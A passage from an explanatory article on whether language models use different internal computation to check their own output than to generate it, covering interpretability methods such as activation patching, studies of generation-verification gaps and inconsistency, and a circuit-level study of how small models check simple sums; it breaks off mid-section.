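# Do language models judge their own output with different internal computation than they use to generate it, and can their self-critique be trusted?

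## Generating, judging and what counts as a different computation

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly producing the next piece and adding it to the text so far. People also use these models to check text, including text that the same model has just produced. Suppose a model working on an arithmetic problem writes "5 + 8 = 16", and the user asks whether that line is right. Writing the line is generation, and answering "valid" or "invalid" is self-evaluation. In self-critique, the model also explains the error and may offer a corrected sum.

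A language model generates and judges its output with the same weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. In generation, the network produces the "16" as output. In self-evaluation, it receives the "16" as input, along with a question about it and the rest of the conversation. Because the same network runs both times, finding out whether the computation differs requires comparing which parts of the network produced each result and what information those parts had.

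### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Numbers can split too: the Qwen 2.5 models in the study by Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), *The Validation Gap*, from which the sum above comes, treat 13 as two tokens, one for each digit. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vector passes through a stack of layers. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at token position *i* in layer *l* as

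$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here *h* is the running vector (the residual stream), *a* is what the layer's attention heads add to it, and *f* is what the layer's MLP adds. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, researchers can split the final vector into the contributions of individual components. Most of the methods below depend on this.

An attention head moves information between positions. At each token, it computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then adds together transformed versions of the vectors at those positions, scaled by the weights. The MLP (multilayer perceptron; some papers call it a feed-forward network) works on one position at a time, and researchers often describe it as a store of learned associations. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary,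 then turns the logits into probabilities. Under greedy decoding, it always outputs the most probable token. The logarithm of the output token's probability, called the log-probability, is the simplest measure of how strongly the model favoured an answer while generating it.

Attention heads cannot use information from later tokens, a restriction called the causal mask. In the example of Jane's apples, if the question "is that right?" follows the sum in the same conversation, it cannot change anything the network computed at the sum's tokens. So the network either does the judging at tokens after the question, or does some of it before the question and uses the result at later tokens.

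### Locating the computation

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside such networks. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge joins two nodes when one reads what the other wrote to the residual stream. A circuit is a small part of this graph that causally accounts for a behaviour. Rai and colleagues describe a standard example, a circuit of two attention heads that continues repeated text. Suppose the text has mentioned "Mr Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and now ends in "Mr D". One head has already recorded, at the token "urs", that a "D" came before it. The other head uses that record to raise the probability of "urs" as the next token. Researchers call a circuit faithful if the model still does the task when they disable everything outside it.

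Researchers usually test whether a component matters with activation patching, which takes three runs. An activation is any intermediate value the network computes.

- Clean run: the model gets a prompt that produces the behaviour under study, and the researcher stores the activations.
- Corrupted run: the model gets a closely matched prompt that does not produce the behaviour.
- Patched run: the model gets the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with the stored clean one.

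If the output moves towards that of the clean run, the component carries information that matters for the behaviour. A "clean" prompt can contain an error. Bertolazzi and colleagues use the prompt with the wrong sum as their clean prompt, because it leads the model to give the verdict "invalid", which they want to explain.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that patching a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If a behaviour needs two components together, corrupting either one damages it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough on its own, corrupting one has no effect because the other still produces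 the behaviour. Patching also traces only the difference between the two prompts. Comparing a correct sum with an incorrect one will find components that respond to the error but miss those that respond to arithmetic in general, and the result supports no conclusion about other kinds of prompt.

Patching every edge in turn is expensive, since each one needs its own run. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass, the gradient calculation that training also uses. For an edge with activation *e*, the estimated effect on an output measure *L* is

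$$(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

which is the change in the activation multiplied by how sensitive the output is to small changes there. The formula assumes that the output responds in a straight line, and often it does not. When Syed and colleagues compared their estimates with true patching effects in a small model, the correlation was weak (R² = 0.27). Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to nonlinear behaviour in the network downstream of the patched component, and offer a score that flags the estimates to distrust. There is a sampling problem as well. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), importance scores vary from input to input even under exact calculation, so a circuit that rests on a finite set of prompts is partly an accident of the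 set. EAP is a good way to draw up a list of candidates. Direct patching then has to confirm them.

Researchers ablate a component by setting its output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and then checking what the model can no longer do. Ablation is less precise than patching because it removes all the information the component carried. It can also understate a component's importance, because backup heads sometimes take over part of an ablated head's work.

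A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read some property from the activations, such as whether the answer is correct. A successful probe proves that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. For this reason, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), rates probing as weak causal evidence and patching as strong.

Researchers steer a model by adding a chosen direction to its residual stream and checking whether its behaviour changes. The direction is often the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. A change in behaviour shows that the direction can influence the output. It is weaker evidence of what the model does without steering, because one direction may represent several concepts, and strong steering may put the network into a state that ordinary text never produces.

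### Three readings of the claim

"Models judge their output with a different computation" could be a claim about activations, about components or about information.

Judging and generating do produce different activations in a language model, but this is uninformative because any two different prompts do the same, even "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A probe that can distinguish judging from generating shows only that their activations differ.

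Applied to components, the claim is that different parts of the model cause the verdict and the answer. To confirm it, a researcher would disable the components that produce the sum and find that the model can still judge sums, then do the reverse. The claim fails if disabling either set ruins both abilities, or if the circuit for one task can also perform the other.

Different circuit diagrams do not establish that a model is using different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) held a copying task fixed and varied only how common the words were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common words differed, but the edges found only in one group's circuit raised accuracy on other groups by 81 to 97% as much as on their own, depending on the model. Repeated extractions for the same group also differed. In the largest model, only about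 a quarter of the edges appeared in all three extractions, yet the circuits performed equally well on each other's test data. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory. They first established by ablation that the rules relied on different components, and their tests then detected the difference. A study of judging needs to use repeated extraction and transfer tests before it can treat a difference in circuits as a difference in mechanism.

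Transfer is harder to test for judging than for copying, because writing and judging end in different words, such as "13" and "invalid". Changing the question therefore causes some difference in the final layers, and a similar difference would probably appear if the user asked whether the sum contained an odd number. The more interesting question is whether the verdict uses the earlier components that compute 5 + 8. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this in four small models, and their results are in the section on arithmetic.

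The claim about information is that the verdict draws on something that did not already determine the answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, make this precise with a distinction from decision neuroscience. In a first-order system, a single signal both selects the answer and sets the confidence in it. For a language model that signal is the log-probability, and under greedy decoding the model outputs the token with the highest log-probability at each step. Such a system can have low confidence in "16", but it has no signal that favours "13" over it. A second-order system has a further signal, partly independent of the first, that can count against an answer already given.

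Kumaran and colleagues compare this with memory. Someone who fails to recall a name may still recognise that the name they came up with is wrong. A network may similarly recognise an error in a finished answer, because the tokens after it can attend to the whole question and answer together. To support the claim, experiments would need to show that the verdict, or an internal signal behind it, tracks correctness better than log-probabilities alone, and that changing that signal changes the verdict. If the verdict adds no information about correctness beyond the log-probabilities, the model is only repeating its earlier preference, and the claim fails.

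Researchers usually report such comparisons as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a model that calls nearly every answer "valid" can have a high AUROC if its confidence is a little lower on the wrong answers, even though it accepts most of them. Some studies report how well an internal signal predicts the model's verdict, which is different from how well it predicts whether the answer is right.

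### Why a separate checker can share the writer's mistakes

Separate components can still rely on the same information. If a model learned the wrong year for a treaty during training, it may write that year and then check it with a circuit that shares no components with the one that wrote it. The check would still find a match, because it compares the year with what the model's weights store. Both circuits come from the same training data and have the same gaps and tendencies, so they are prone to the same mistakes, and checking may increase confidence without improving accuracy.

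A second pass may catch a slip, where the weights hold the right year but the model failed to retrieve it while writing. The value of self-critique as quality control depends heavily on how many of a model's errors are slips, and also on how often the checker accepts right answers and wrong ones. The section on quality control gives the calculation.

### Whose text the model is judging

Experiments on judging also differ in where the judged text comes from. Many ask a model to judge text that it did not write, such as a student's solution, another model's answer or an error that the researchers planted. Bertolazzi and colleagues build their problems from eight templates and insert the wrong number themselves, so no model wrote the "16" in their prompts. Kumaran and colleagues have a model answer trivia questions, then show it its own answers in a later prompt and, for comparison, foils, which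 are answers it did not give.

Text can also look like the model's own when it isn't. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the assistant's. Researchers can put any sentence into the assistant's turn, or present something the model wrote as the user's. They can therefore vary actual and apparent authorship independently, and test the effect of the label by changing only the label.

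Text is on-policy when the model under test has just produced it, and off-policy when it comes from another source, such as a person, a template, a different model or an older version of the same one. A planted error, such as "16" after "5 + 8 =", is off-policy, and the model would often have rated it improbable, so the probabilities that drive generation could be enough to expose it. But if the model wrote "16" itself under greedy decoding, it had rated that token the most probable. Success on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a model can catch its own, and a circuit that researchers trace on templates may show only how the model checks arithmetic it didn't write.

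## Comparing a model's answers with its verdicts

Researchers can gather some of the evidence without access to a model's activations. They ask the model a set of questions, separately ask it to judge candidate answers to the same questions, and compare its accuracy at answering and at judging. If it judges better than it answers, the difference is called a generation-verification gap. Whether the model judges better, and by how much, depends on the task, how the researchers adjust for guessing, and who wrote the candidate answers.

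### Why checking might be easier than producing

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. In 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science, the solver must set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list is true. Finding such a setting may require searching through many combinations, while checking one takes a single pass through the list.

Recognising a name is also often easier than recalling it. The question "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" supplies the name that a model would otherwise have to recall.

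A verdict is also shorter than an answer. It is usually a choice between two tokens, while an answer may have many, and a mistake in any of them can make the whole answer wrong. Verdicts are easier to get right by luck as well, because random guessing gets half of yes/no questions right on average but almost no open-ended ones.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) sorts generation-verification gaps into three classes. A factual gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it. Researchers can score it objectively and trace it to particular training sentences. A computational gap arises where finding a solution takes more work than checking one, as in 3-SAT. Researchers can score it just as easily, but its origin in the training data is hard to find because models seem to learn procedures from many scattered examples. An aesthetic gap arises where a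 model can prefer better writing than it can produce, and scoring it is a matter of judgement.

A gap between how well a model answers and how well it checks in one class of tasks is not evidence of a gap in another, and in some tasks checking is not much easier than answering. For example, unless it takes a shortcut such as looking at the last digit, a model that checks 5 + 8 = 16 has to do most of the work of adding 5 and 8.

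### Defining the gap

For factual questions, Davidson and colleagues write each fact as a subject *x*, a relation *r* and a right answer *y\**, such as France, capital and Paris. The generation score of a model *m* on a set of facts *D* is the average probability that it gives the right answer:

$$U_G(m, D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,r,y^*)\sim D}\left[P_m(y = y^* \mid x, r)\right]$$

For verification, a user proposes a candidate. With probability α the candidate is a plausible wrong answer *ỹ*, such as London, and otherwise it is the right one. Writing 1 for the verdict "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", the verification score is

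$$U_V(m, \alpha, D) = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\alpha)\,P_m(1 \mid x, r, y^*) + \alpha\,P_m(0 \mid x, r, \tilde{y})\right]$$

averaged over the facts and over the possible wrong candidates. A model can score well here without any knowledge. If only a tenth of the candidates are wrong, a model that accepts everything scores 0.9. Davidson and colleagues therefore also define a corrected score, which subtracts what the better of the two blanket policies would earn:

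$$U_V'(m, \alpha, D) = U_V(m, \alpha, D) - \max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$$

Self-evaluation needs a different version, in which the candidate comes from the model itself. The share of wrong candidates is then the model's own error rate, α<sub>m</sub> = 1 − U<sub>G</sub>. The self-consistency score and the resulting gap are

$$U_{SV}(m, D) = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\alpha_m)\,P_m(1 \mid x, r, y^*) + \alpha_m\,P_m(0 \mid x, r, \tilde{y})\right], \qquad \Delta = U_{SV} - U_G$$

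where *ỹ* is now a wrong answer that the model itself produced. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, accepts 90% of its right answers and rejects 60% of its wrong ones. Its self-consistency score is 0.54 + 0.24 = 0.78, so Δ is 0.18. The definition of Δ has no correction for blanket policies, however. A model that is right a tenth of the time and rejects everything it writes has a self-consistency score of 0.9 and a Δ of 0.8, although its verdicts carry no information.

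An older definition avoids this problem. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model's answers improve when its own verdicts decide which ones to keep. If *J(f)* is the average quality of the answers from model *f*, and *f[w(û<sub>g</sub>)]* is the same set of answers reweighted by the scores of a verifier *g*, then

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

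and self-evaluation is the case where *g* is *f*. In the example above, 70% of the answers survive the filter and 77% of the survivors are right, a gap of 17 points. A verifier that gives every answer the same score leaves the mixture unchanged, and the gap is zero.

### How training opens and closes a factual gap

Nobody outside the companies that train large models knows how often a given fact appeared in the training data, which makes it hard to say why a model recognises one fact and recalls another. Davidson and colleagues got around this by inventing 150 facts, in areas such as medicine, politics and religion, and writing ten paraphrased sentences for each. One invented fact is that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained models on the sentences and tested them with questions that never appeared in training: what cures the disease, whether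 Hoibalbali does, and whether some wrong candidate does. To offset any tendency to say yes, they asked both whether each answer was correct and whether it was incorrect. They used two sizes of model from each of four open families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion.

In all eight models, verification improved before generation. For a time, the models judged facts with accuracy well above chance but could almost never produce those facts themselves. The gap usually closed with more training, though the smaller Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The training loss, the error measure that developers watch, fell smoothly throughout, so developers could not tell from it when the gap opened or closed.

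Davidson and colleagues then trained the models further on about a thousand unrelated sentences based on Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed. The accuracy of their verdicts declined more slowly and then levelled off, remaining higher in larger models and in those that had trained on the facts for longer.

In a final experiment, Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences to give each fact a new answer. The models soon produced the new answer instead of the old one, but when asked to judge the answers, they accepted both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. The new sentences never stated that the old answer was wrong, and real updates seldom do either. For example, an article about a new prime minister may not mention that the previous one no longer holds the post.

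A single stored association could produce all of these results, although they may look like evidence for separate mechanisms, one of which learns faster and forgets more slowly. Suppose that training gradually strengthens a link between the disease and the name Hoibalbali. To generate the name, the model must rate its tokens above every alternative, but to accept the name when a question supplies it, the model needs only a link noticeably stronger than the one to a random candidate. A weak link would be enough for verification but not for generation, so verification would appear first as the link grew and last longer as it faded. After an update, the disease would be linked to both the old name and the new one. The output would switch because only one answer can be the most probable, but a yes/no question tests each candidate separately, so both could pass. Davidson and colleagues did not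 look inside the models, and their data fit this account as well as one with two circuits.

The researchers supplied all the candidates in these experiments. The study shows that models can recognise a supplied fact that they cannot produce. It defines the self-consistency version of the gap but does not test it, so it does not show how well models detect their own wrong answers.

### The same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

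Davidson and colleagues could not control the training of commercial models, so they compared facts that the public record covers unevenly: closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. They tested three sizes each of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3, the companies' flagship model families in spring 2026. Where coverage was thinnest, the models could neither produce nor verify the facts. With more coverage, a gap appeared between their scores for producing facts and for verifying them. With the most coverage, both scores were high. Index values reached this last stage for earlier years than basketball scores did, and lottery numbers never fully reached it.

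For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time, accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Suppose two people give different scores for one of these games and one of them is right. If the model's verdicts on the two scores are independent, it accepts only the right score 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or rejects both.

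When scores are averaged over the three subjects, the evidence for a real advantage in verification is much weaker than it appears from the raw figures. GPT 5.4 scored 0.45 on generation and 0.73 on verification, and the largest Gemini model scored 0.65 and 0.83. Half the candidates were right, so models that recalled answers at those rates and guessed the rest would have scored 0.725 and 0.825 on verification. Recall and guessing are therefore enough to explain the averages. The results for basketball and the invented facts do show some ability to recognise facts beyond the ability to recall them. On basketball, GPT 5.4 scored 0.84 on verification, while recall and guessing would give 0.75. On the invented facts, recall was near zero but the verdicts were still well above chance. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test, had the widest raw gap, 0.39, but it produced none of the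 facts and its verdicts were less accurate than guessing.

More reasoning barely changed how many facts the models could produce, and it made the GPT models' verdicts more lenient. When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of GPT 5.4 Mini from low to medium, it accepted 91% of true statements, up from 71%, and rejected 43% of false ones, down from 54%. None of the models declined to give a verdict, even those that often declined to produce an answer. Using a different company's model as the checker did not remove the shared errors. GPT 5.4 and the mid-sized Gemini model accepted the same false share prices 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

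Questions about the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs, showed a slight sign of the multi-verse state. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the given rank in a neighbouring week than at rejecting another song from the top ten. They may have failed to update, but a simpler explanation is that they had learned which songs held each rank but only roughly when.

When the candidates come from the model itself, the factual gap is harder to find. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from models of several families, and had each model score its own answers. They found no gap for Qwen-2 models on a set of factual questions. On mathematics problems, small models such as Llama-2 7B gained nothing from filtering by their own verdicts under nearly all the scoring methods, even though they solved a fair number of the problems. Larger models did gain,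 and with some methods the gain, relative to the room left for improvement, grew steadily with the amount of computation used in training. Some mid-sized models gained nothing when the score was the probability of the word "Correct", but gained when they wrote out a justification first.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that the gap had closed because those facts had enough coverage in training. Too little coverage would also leave no gap. The source of the candidate answers may matter too, since a model is probably less likely to reject a wrong answer it favoured than one a researcher picked.

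### When answers and verdicts contradict each other

A model can get the same score for answering questions as for judging answers and still contradict itself on individual questions. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) begins with an example from September 2023, in which ChatGPT gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8 but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

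They measured how often this happens. On some tasks they asked the model for a deliberately wrong answer as well as a right one, then asked it whether each answer was right. They counted the model as consistent if its verdict matched what it had been trying to write. Without the deliberately wrong answers, a model that always says yes would get a perfect consistency score. On other tasks they showed the model its answer beside an alternative, in random order, and checked which one it chose. Random guessing would score 50% on both kinds of task. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time on average, with 95% on trivia questions and 62% on a puzzle that required changing one number in an equation to reach a new total.

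A model can make a mistake and then confirm it, so consistency does not guarantee accuracy. On the trivia task, though, answers that the model (Alpaca-30B) confirmed were right about ten percentage points more often than those it contradicted. Li and colleagues made use of this by retraining the model only on its consistent pairs of answers and verdicts. Its consistency rose from about 60% to more than 90%, and on average both its answers and its verdicts became more accurate, even though the researchers had supplied no correct answers.

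These figures are three years old, and models no longer stumble over 7 + 8. They are still inconsistent, as Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found when they tested 18 current models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions come in families of four close variants, which may change a name, the order of the clauses or a detail of a picture. Some of these changes alter the right answer, so the test covers more than rewording. Each model answered each question six times. If *c* of the *n* answers to a question are right, the chance that *k* answers drawn from them are all right is

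$$\text{pass}^k = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{c-i}{n-i}$$

and the score for a family is the product of this figure over its four questions. The best five models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right four times on all four variants, they averaged 86%. The highest score was 92%, from GPT-6.2 Astra.

Kelly and colleagues' results affect how to read studies that ask models to judge their own answers, though their own study did not do this. If a model sometimes answers the same question differently, some contradictions between its answers and its verdicts will be ordinary variation between runs. A researcher has to subtract the rate of that variation before attributing the remaining contradictions to a difference between answering and judging. Verdicts also vary, including between rating formats, as the section on models used as judges describes.

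The exam also gives a rough idea of how many errors are slips. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family scores came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, repeated most of its errors on every try. It was right 97.8% of the time with one try and only 97.9% with four. Most wrong answers in the test involved misreading an image. Slips were clearer in simple text procedures, where nearly all the failures came from the smallest models. In 42 of 132 such failures, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different one.

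### Why a low probability need not mean a low opinion

Another way to look for contradictions is to compare the probability a model gives to an answer while generating with the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked if the answer is right. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* that the two probabilities should not match even in a perfectly coherent system, because the generation probability depends on how common an answer is as well as how correct it is. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be correct answers to the same question, but a model is more likely to output the everyday phrase. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, but a model asked for an example will name helium far more often.

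To separate the two, Rodriguez and colleagues imagine a rational agent that is unsure which answers are right. The agent holds a probability distribution over complete lists that mark every possible answer as right or wrong. Its validator probability for an answer *y*, written *p<sub>V</sub>*, is the total probability of the lists that mark *y* as right. To generate, it draws a list and picks one of the answers marked right, favouring common ones. The probability of generating *y*, written *p<sub>G</sub>*, is therefore *p<sub>V</sub>* multiplied by the average chance of picking *y* when it counts as right. If someone asks the agent for a wrong answer instead, the probability of *y*, written *p<sub>G′</sub>*, is 1 − *p<sub>V</sub>* multiplied by the average chance of picking *y* when it counts as wrong. Dividing one relation by the other gives

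$$\frac{p_V}{1-p_V} = \frac{p_G}{p_{G'}} \cdot r$$

where *r* is the average chance of picking *y* as a wrong answer, divided by the average chance of picking it as a right one. If *y* is about equally common in both roles, *r* is close to 1. The logarithm of the odds in favour of *y* is then roughly log *p<sub>G</sub>* − log *p<sub>G′</sub>*. In practice, the researcher takes the log-probability of the answer after a normal prompt and subtracts its log-probability after a prompt that asks for an incorrect answer. A cheaper version subtracts the log-probability of the answer with no question at all.

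The correction removed part of the apparent contradiction without any training. On a set of responses to detailed writing instructions, raw log-probabilities from Gemma-2-9b-it separated right from wrong responses with an AUROC of 0.575, barely better than chance. The correction that needs less computation raised the AUROC to 0.81 and the correlation with the model's verdicts from 0.16 to 0.44. On computer code, tested with a larger Gemma model, the same correction improved the AUROC but lowered the correlation with the verdicts from 0.34 to 0.22. The version that asks for a wrong answer improved both.

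A verdict may predict correctness better than the raw log-probability only because it is free of the effects of word frequency and length. Such a result therefore does not by itself establish the previous section's claim that a verdict draws on information that did not already determine the answer. A fairer test would also compare the verdict with a log-probability corrected for those effects.

Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models, partly on labelled examples, so that the corrected generation score ranked answers in the same order as the verdicts. The method, FLORA, raised the correlation on the writing task from 0.36 to 0.63 without making the verdicts less accurate. But the candidate answers were fixed in advance and came largely from other models, and the study does not show that FLORA improves the answers a model itself generates. The researchers also had to assume that *r* is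 near 1, because *r* cannot be measured.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A model's yes/no verdict can also differ from its written critique. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to answer a question, say whether an answer had flaws, and describe a flaw, all with the same weights. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story.

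The researchers compared the three abilities on one scale by having a model write two answers and measuring the quality of the answer each method selected. For generation, the baseline, they chose an answer at random. For discrimination, they chose the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. For critique, the model criticized each answer, people judged how valid and serious the criticisms were, and the researchers chose the answer with the less serious criticism.

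On summaries, choosing answers by discrimination gave better results than choosing them by critique. The models' ratings evidently reflected something about answer quality that their criticisms left out, and the gap did not narrow in larger models. The same held for 3-SAT. On addition and a reading-comprehension test, critique did better. People had filtered the criticisms, which gives critique an advantage, so its deficit on summaries may be larger than these results show.

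The models may have noticed faults and failed to mention them, but Saunders and colleagues point out another possibility. A model may pick up from the style of a summary that it resembles the work of a careless writer, and rate it as probably flawed without having found any particular flaw. The model would then have no specific flaw to report in its critique. In either case, a critique that names no fault is weaker evidence of a good answer than it seems, and a numerical rating may add useful information for quality control.

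### When generation outruns understanding

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) seem to reach the opposite conclusion to Davidson and colleagues. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language tasks, including dialogue, summarising and common-sense questions. On ten of the tasks, at least one of the models was better than people at writing a response but worse at choosing the right response from a list. When GPT-4 had to choose the right summary of an article, it was always correct if the alternatives were obviously unrelated. When the alternatives were subtly wrong, its accuracy fell to 19%, while people's accuracy stayed high.

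West and colleagues also asked models questions about text the models had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, and then answered that the friends had sketched only one design. The models often made errors of this kind. For this part of the comparison with people, the researchers assumed, without testing, that human authors could answer such questions about their own writing.

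Davidson and colleagues compare a model's verification with its own generation, while West and colleagues ask whether a model understands as much as a person who writes equally well. A model can verify better than it generates and still verify worse than such a person. The studies also use different tasks, and a short fact leaves less to misread than a story does. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its scores don't show how well current models perform. Still, the effect of subtle alternatives suggests that testing a checker only on obvious errors can overstate its ability.

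### Training one ability and testing the other

A more direct test of whether two abilities share internal computation is to train one and see whether the other improves. Chen, Wang and colleagues did this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), using Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model to solve mathematics problems, with a program rewarding correct final answers. They trained another copy only to judge solutions it had written itself, half of them right and half wrong, and rewarded correct verdicts. The solutions always came from the current version of the model, so this training was on-policy, unlike most of the work above.

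After a thousand training steps, the copies trained only to judge solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them. Averaged over six sets of problems, the judging copies scored 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% in order of size, and the solving copies scored 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%. The judging copies also wrote less, and at 7 billion parameters they used about a quarter as many tokens per problem as the solving copies.

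These figures show that the two kinds of practice ended up level, but not how much either one helped. The best comparison for that comes from the smallest model, tested on 500 mathematics problems with its most common answer across several attempts counted as final. The untrained model scored 52.2%, the copy trained on solving 54.2% and the copy trained on judging 55.2%. Practice at judging therefore improved solving, but only by 3 percentage points.

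Practice at solving improved judging less than practice at judging improved solving. The smallest model's verdicts on its own solutions did not improve as it got better at solving. When the models judged another model's solutions, practice at solving left the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy almost unchanged, lowered the 3-billion model's by 4.6 points and raised the 7-billion model's by 4.4. The 7-billion model's gain is nearly as large as the 5.0 points from practice at judging, so the difference between the two directions may not hold in larger models, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

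The transfer suggests that solving and judging share computation, because a reward for correct verdicts would have no obvious way to improve solutions if the two ran on entirely separate components. A likely explanation is that a model judges a solution partly by working through the problem again, so practice at judging is also practice at solving. The evidence is indirect, however, because training adjusts weights throughout the network and can change general behavior, such as how long a model reasons before it answers. The much shorter solutions show that such behavior did change.

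The weak transfer from solving to judging also does not establish that the circuits are separate. A model may judge an answer by running the whole solving circuit and then comparing the result with the proposed answer. Practice at solving would not train the comparison, so verdicts could stay poor while the shared part improved. Test scores cannot distinguish this arrangement from two independent circuits. To do that, researchers have to intervene on the components themselves, which they have done most fully for simple addition.

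## Tracing how models compute sums and check them

Bertolazzi and colleagues traced two circuits in each of four small models, one that computes a sum and one that checks a worked solution containing a sum. The models were Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a version of it trained for mathematics (Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B), Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters). All four computed every sum in the experiment correctly, yet they often accepted a wrong result that was already in the prompt.

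### The prompts and the circuits

Each prompt opens with a question such as "Does the following reasoning chain contain any mistakes?", followed by a short word problem and its solution. In one example, Jane has 5 apples and buys 8 more. The solution computes "5 + 8 = 13" and then states the answer, 13 apples. The prompt ends with "The above reasoning is", and the model's next word is the verdict. Because the question comes first, the model can start checking the solution while processing its tokens.

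Filling the eight templates with different names, objects and numbers gave 6,000 pairs of prompts for each template and type of error. Every problem added two single-digit numbers, and both right and wrong results lay between 10 and 19. Each pair had a correct prompt and one with a wrong number, either in the sum ("5 + 8 = 16", then 13 apples) or in the answer ("5 + 8 = 13", then 16 apples). A model got credit for a pair only if it accepted the correct prompt and rejected the flawed one, so random verdicts would score 25% and accepting every prompt would score zero.

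| Model | Error in the sum only | Error in the answer only | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

These scores are averages over eight templates, and a template's wording could matter a great deal. Phi-3-Mini's scores of about 89% have a standard deviation of 27 points across the templates, which suggests that it did very badly on at least one.

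To trace the checking circuits, Bertolazzi and colleagues kept only the pairs that a model had judged correctly. They used edge attribution patching to rank edges by their estimated effect on the difference between the logits for "invalid" and "valid". Starting with the top 100 edges, they added 20 at a time until the circuit alone reproduced that difference almost exactly. Their measure of faithfulness is

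$$\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{C_i(\text{invalid}) - C_i(\text{valid})}{M_i(\text{invalid}) - M_i(\text{valid})}$$

where *M* is a logit from the full model, *C* is the same logit from the circuit, and the sum runs over *N* pairs. The search stopped between 99% and 101%. It took 100 to 900 edges, less than 0.1% of the total.

The researchers then looked for edges that recurred across templates. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they found 245 such edges for errors in the sum and 53 for errors in the answer. The two circuits share 49 edges. That is 92% of the smaller circuit, the figure Bertolazzi and colleagues emphasise when they describe a single circuit for both types of error, but only 20% of the edges that appear in at least one circuit. Better evidence for a common core is that the 49 shared edges, running alone, recover about 80% of the logit difference for both types of error. This evidence is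 weaker for the mathematics model, whose 20 shared edges recover less than half.

### Heads that compare digits

Most edges in the checking circuits are in the middle layers, at the tokens of the final answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues found attention heads there that compare the number in the answer with the number in the sum, and named them consistency heads.

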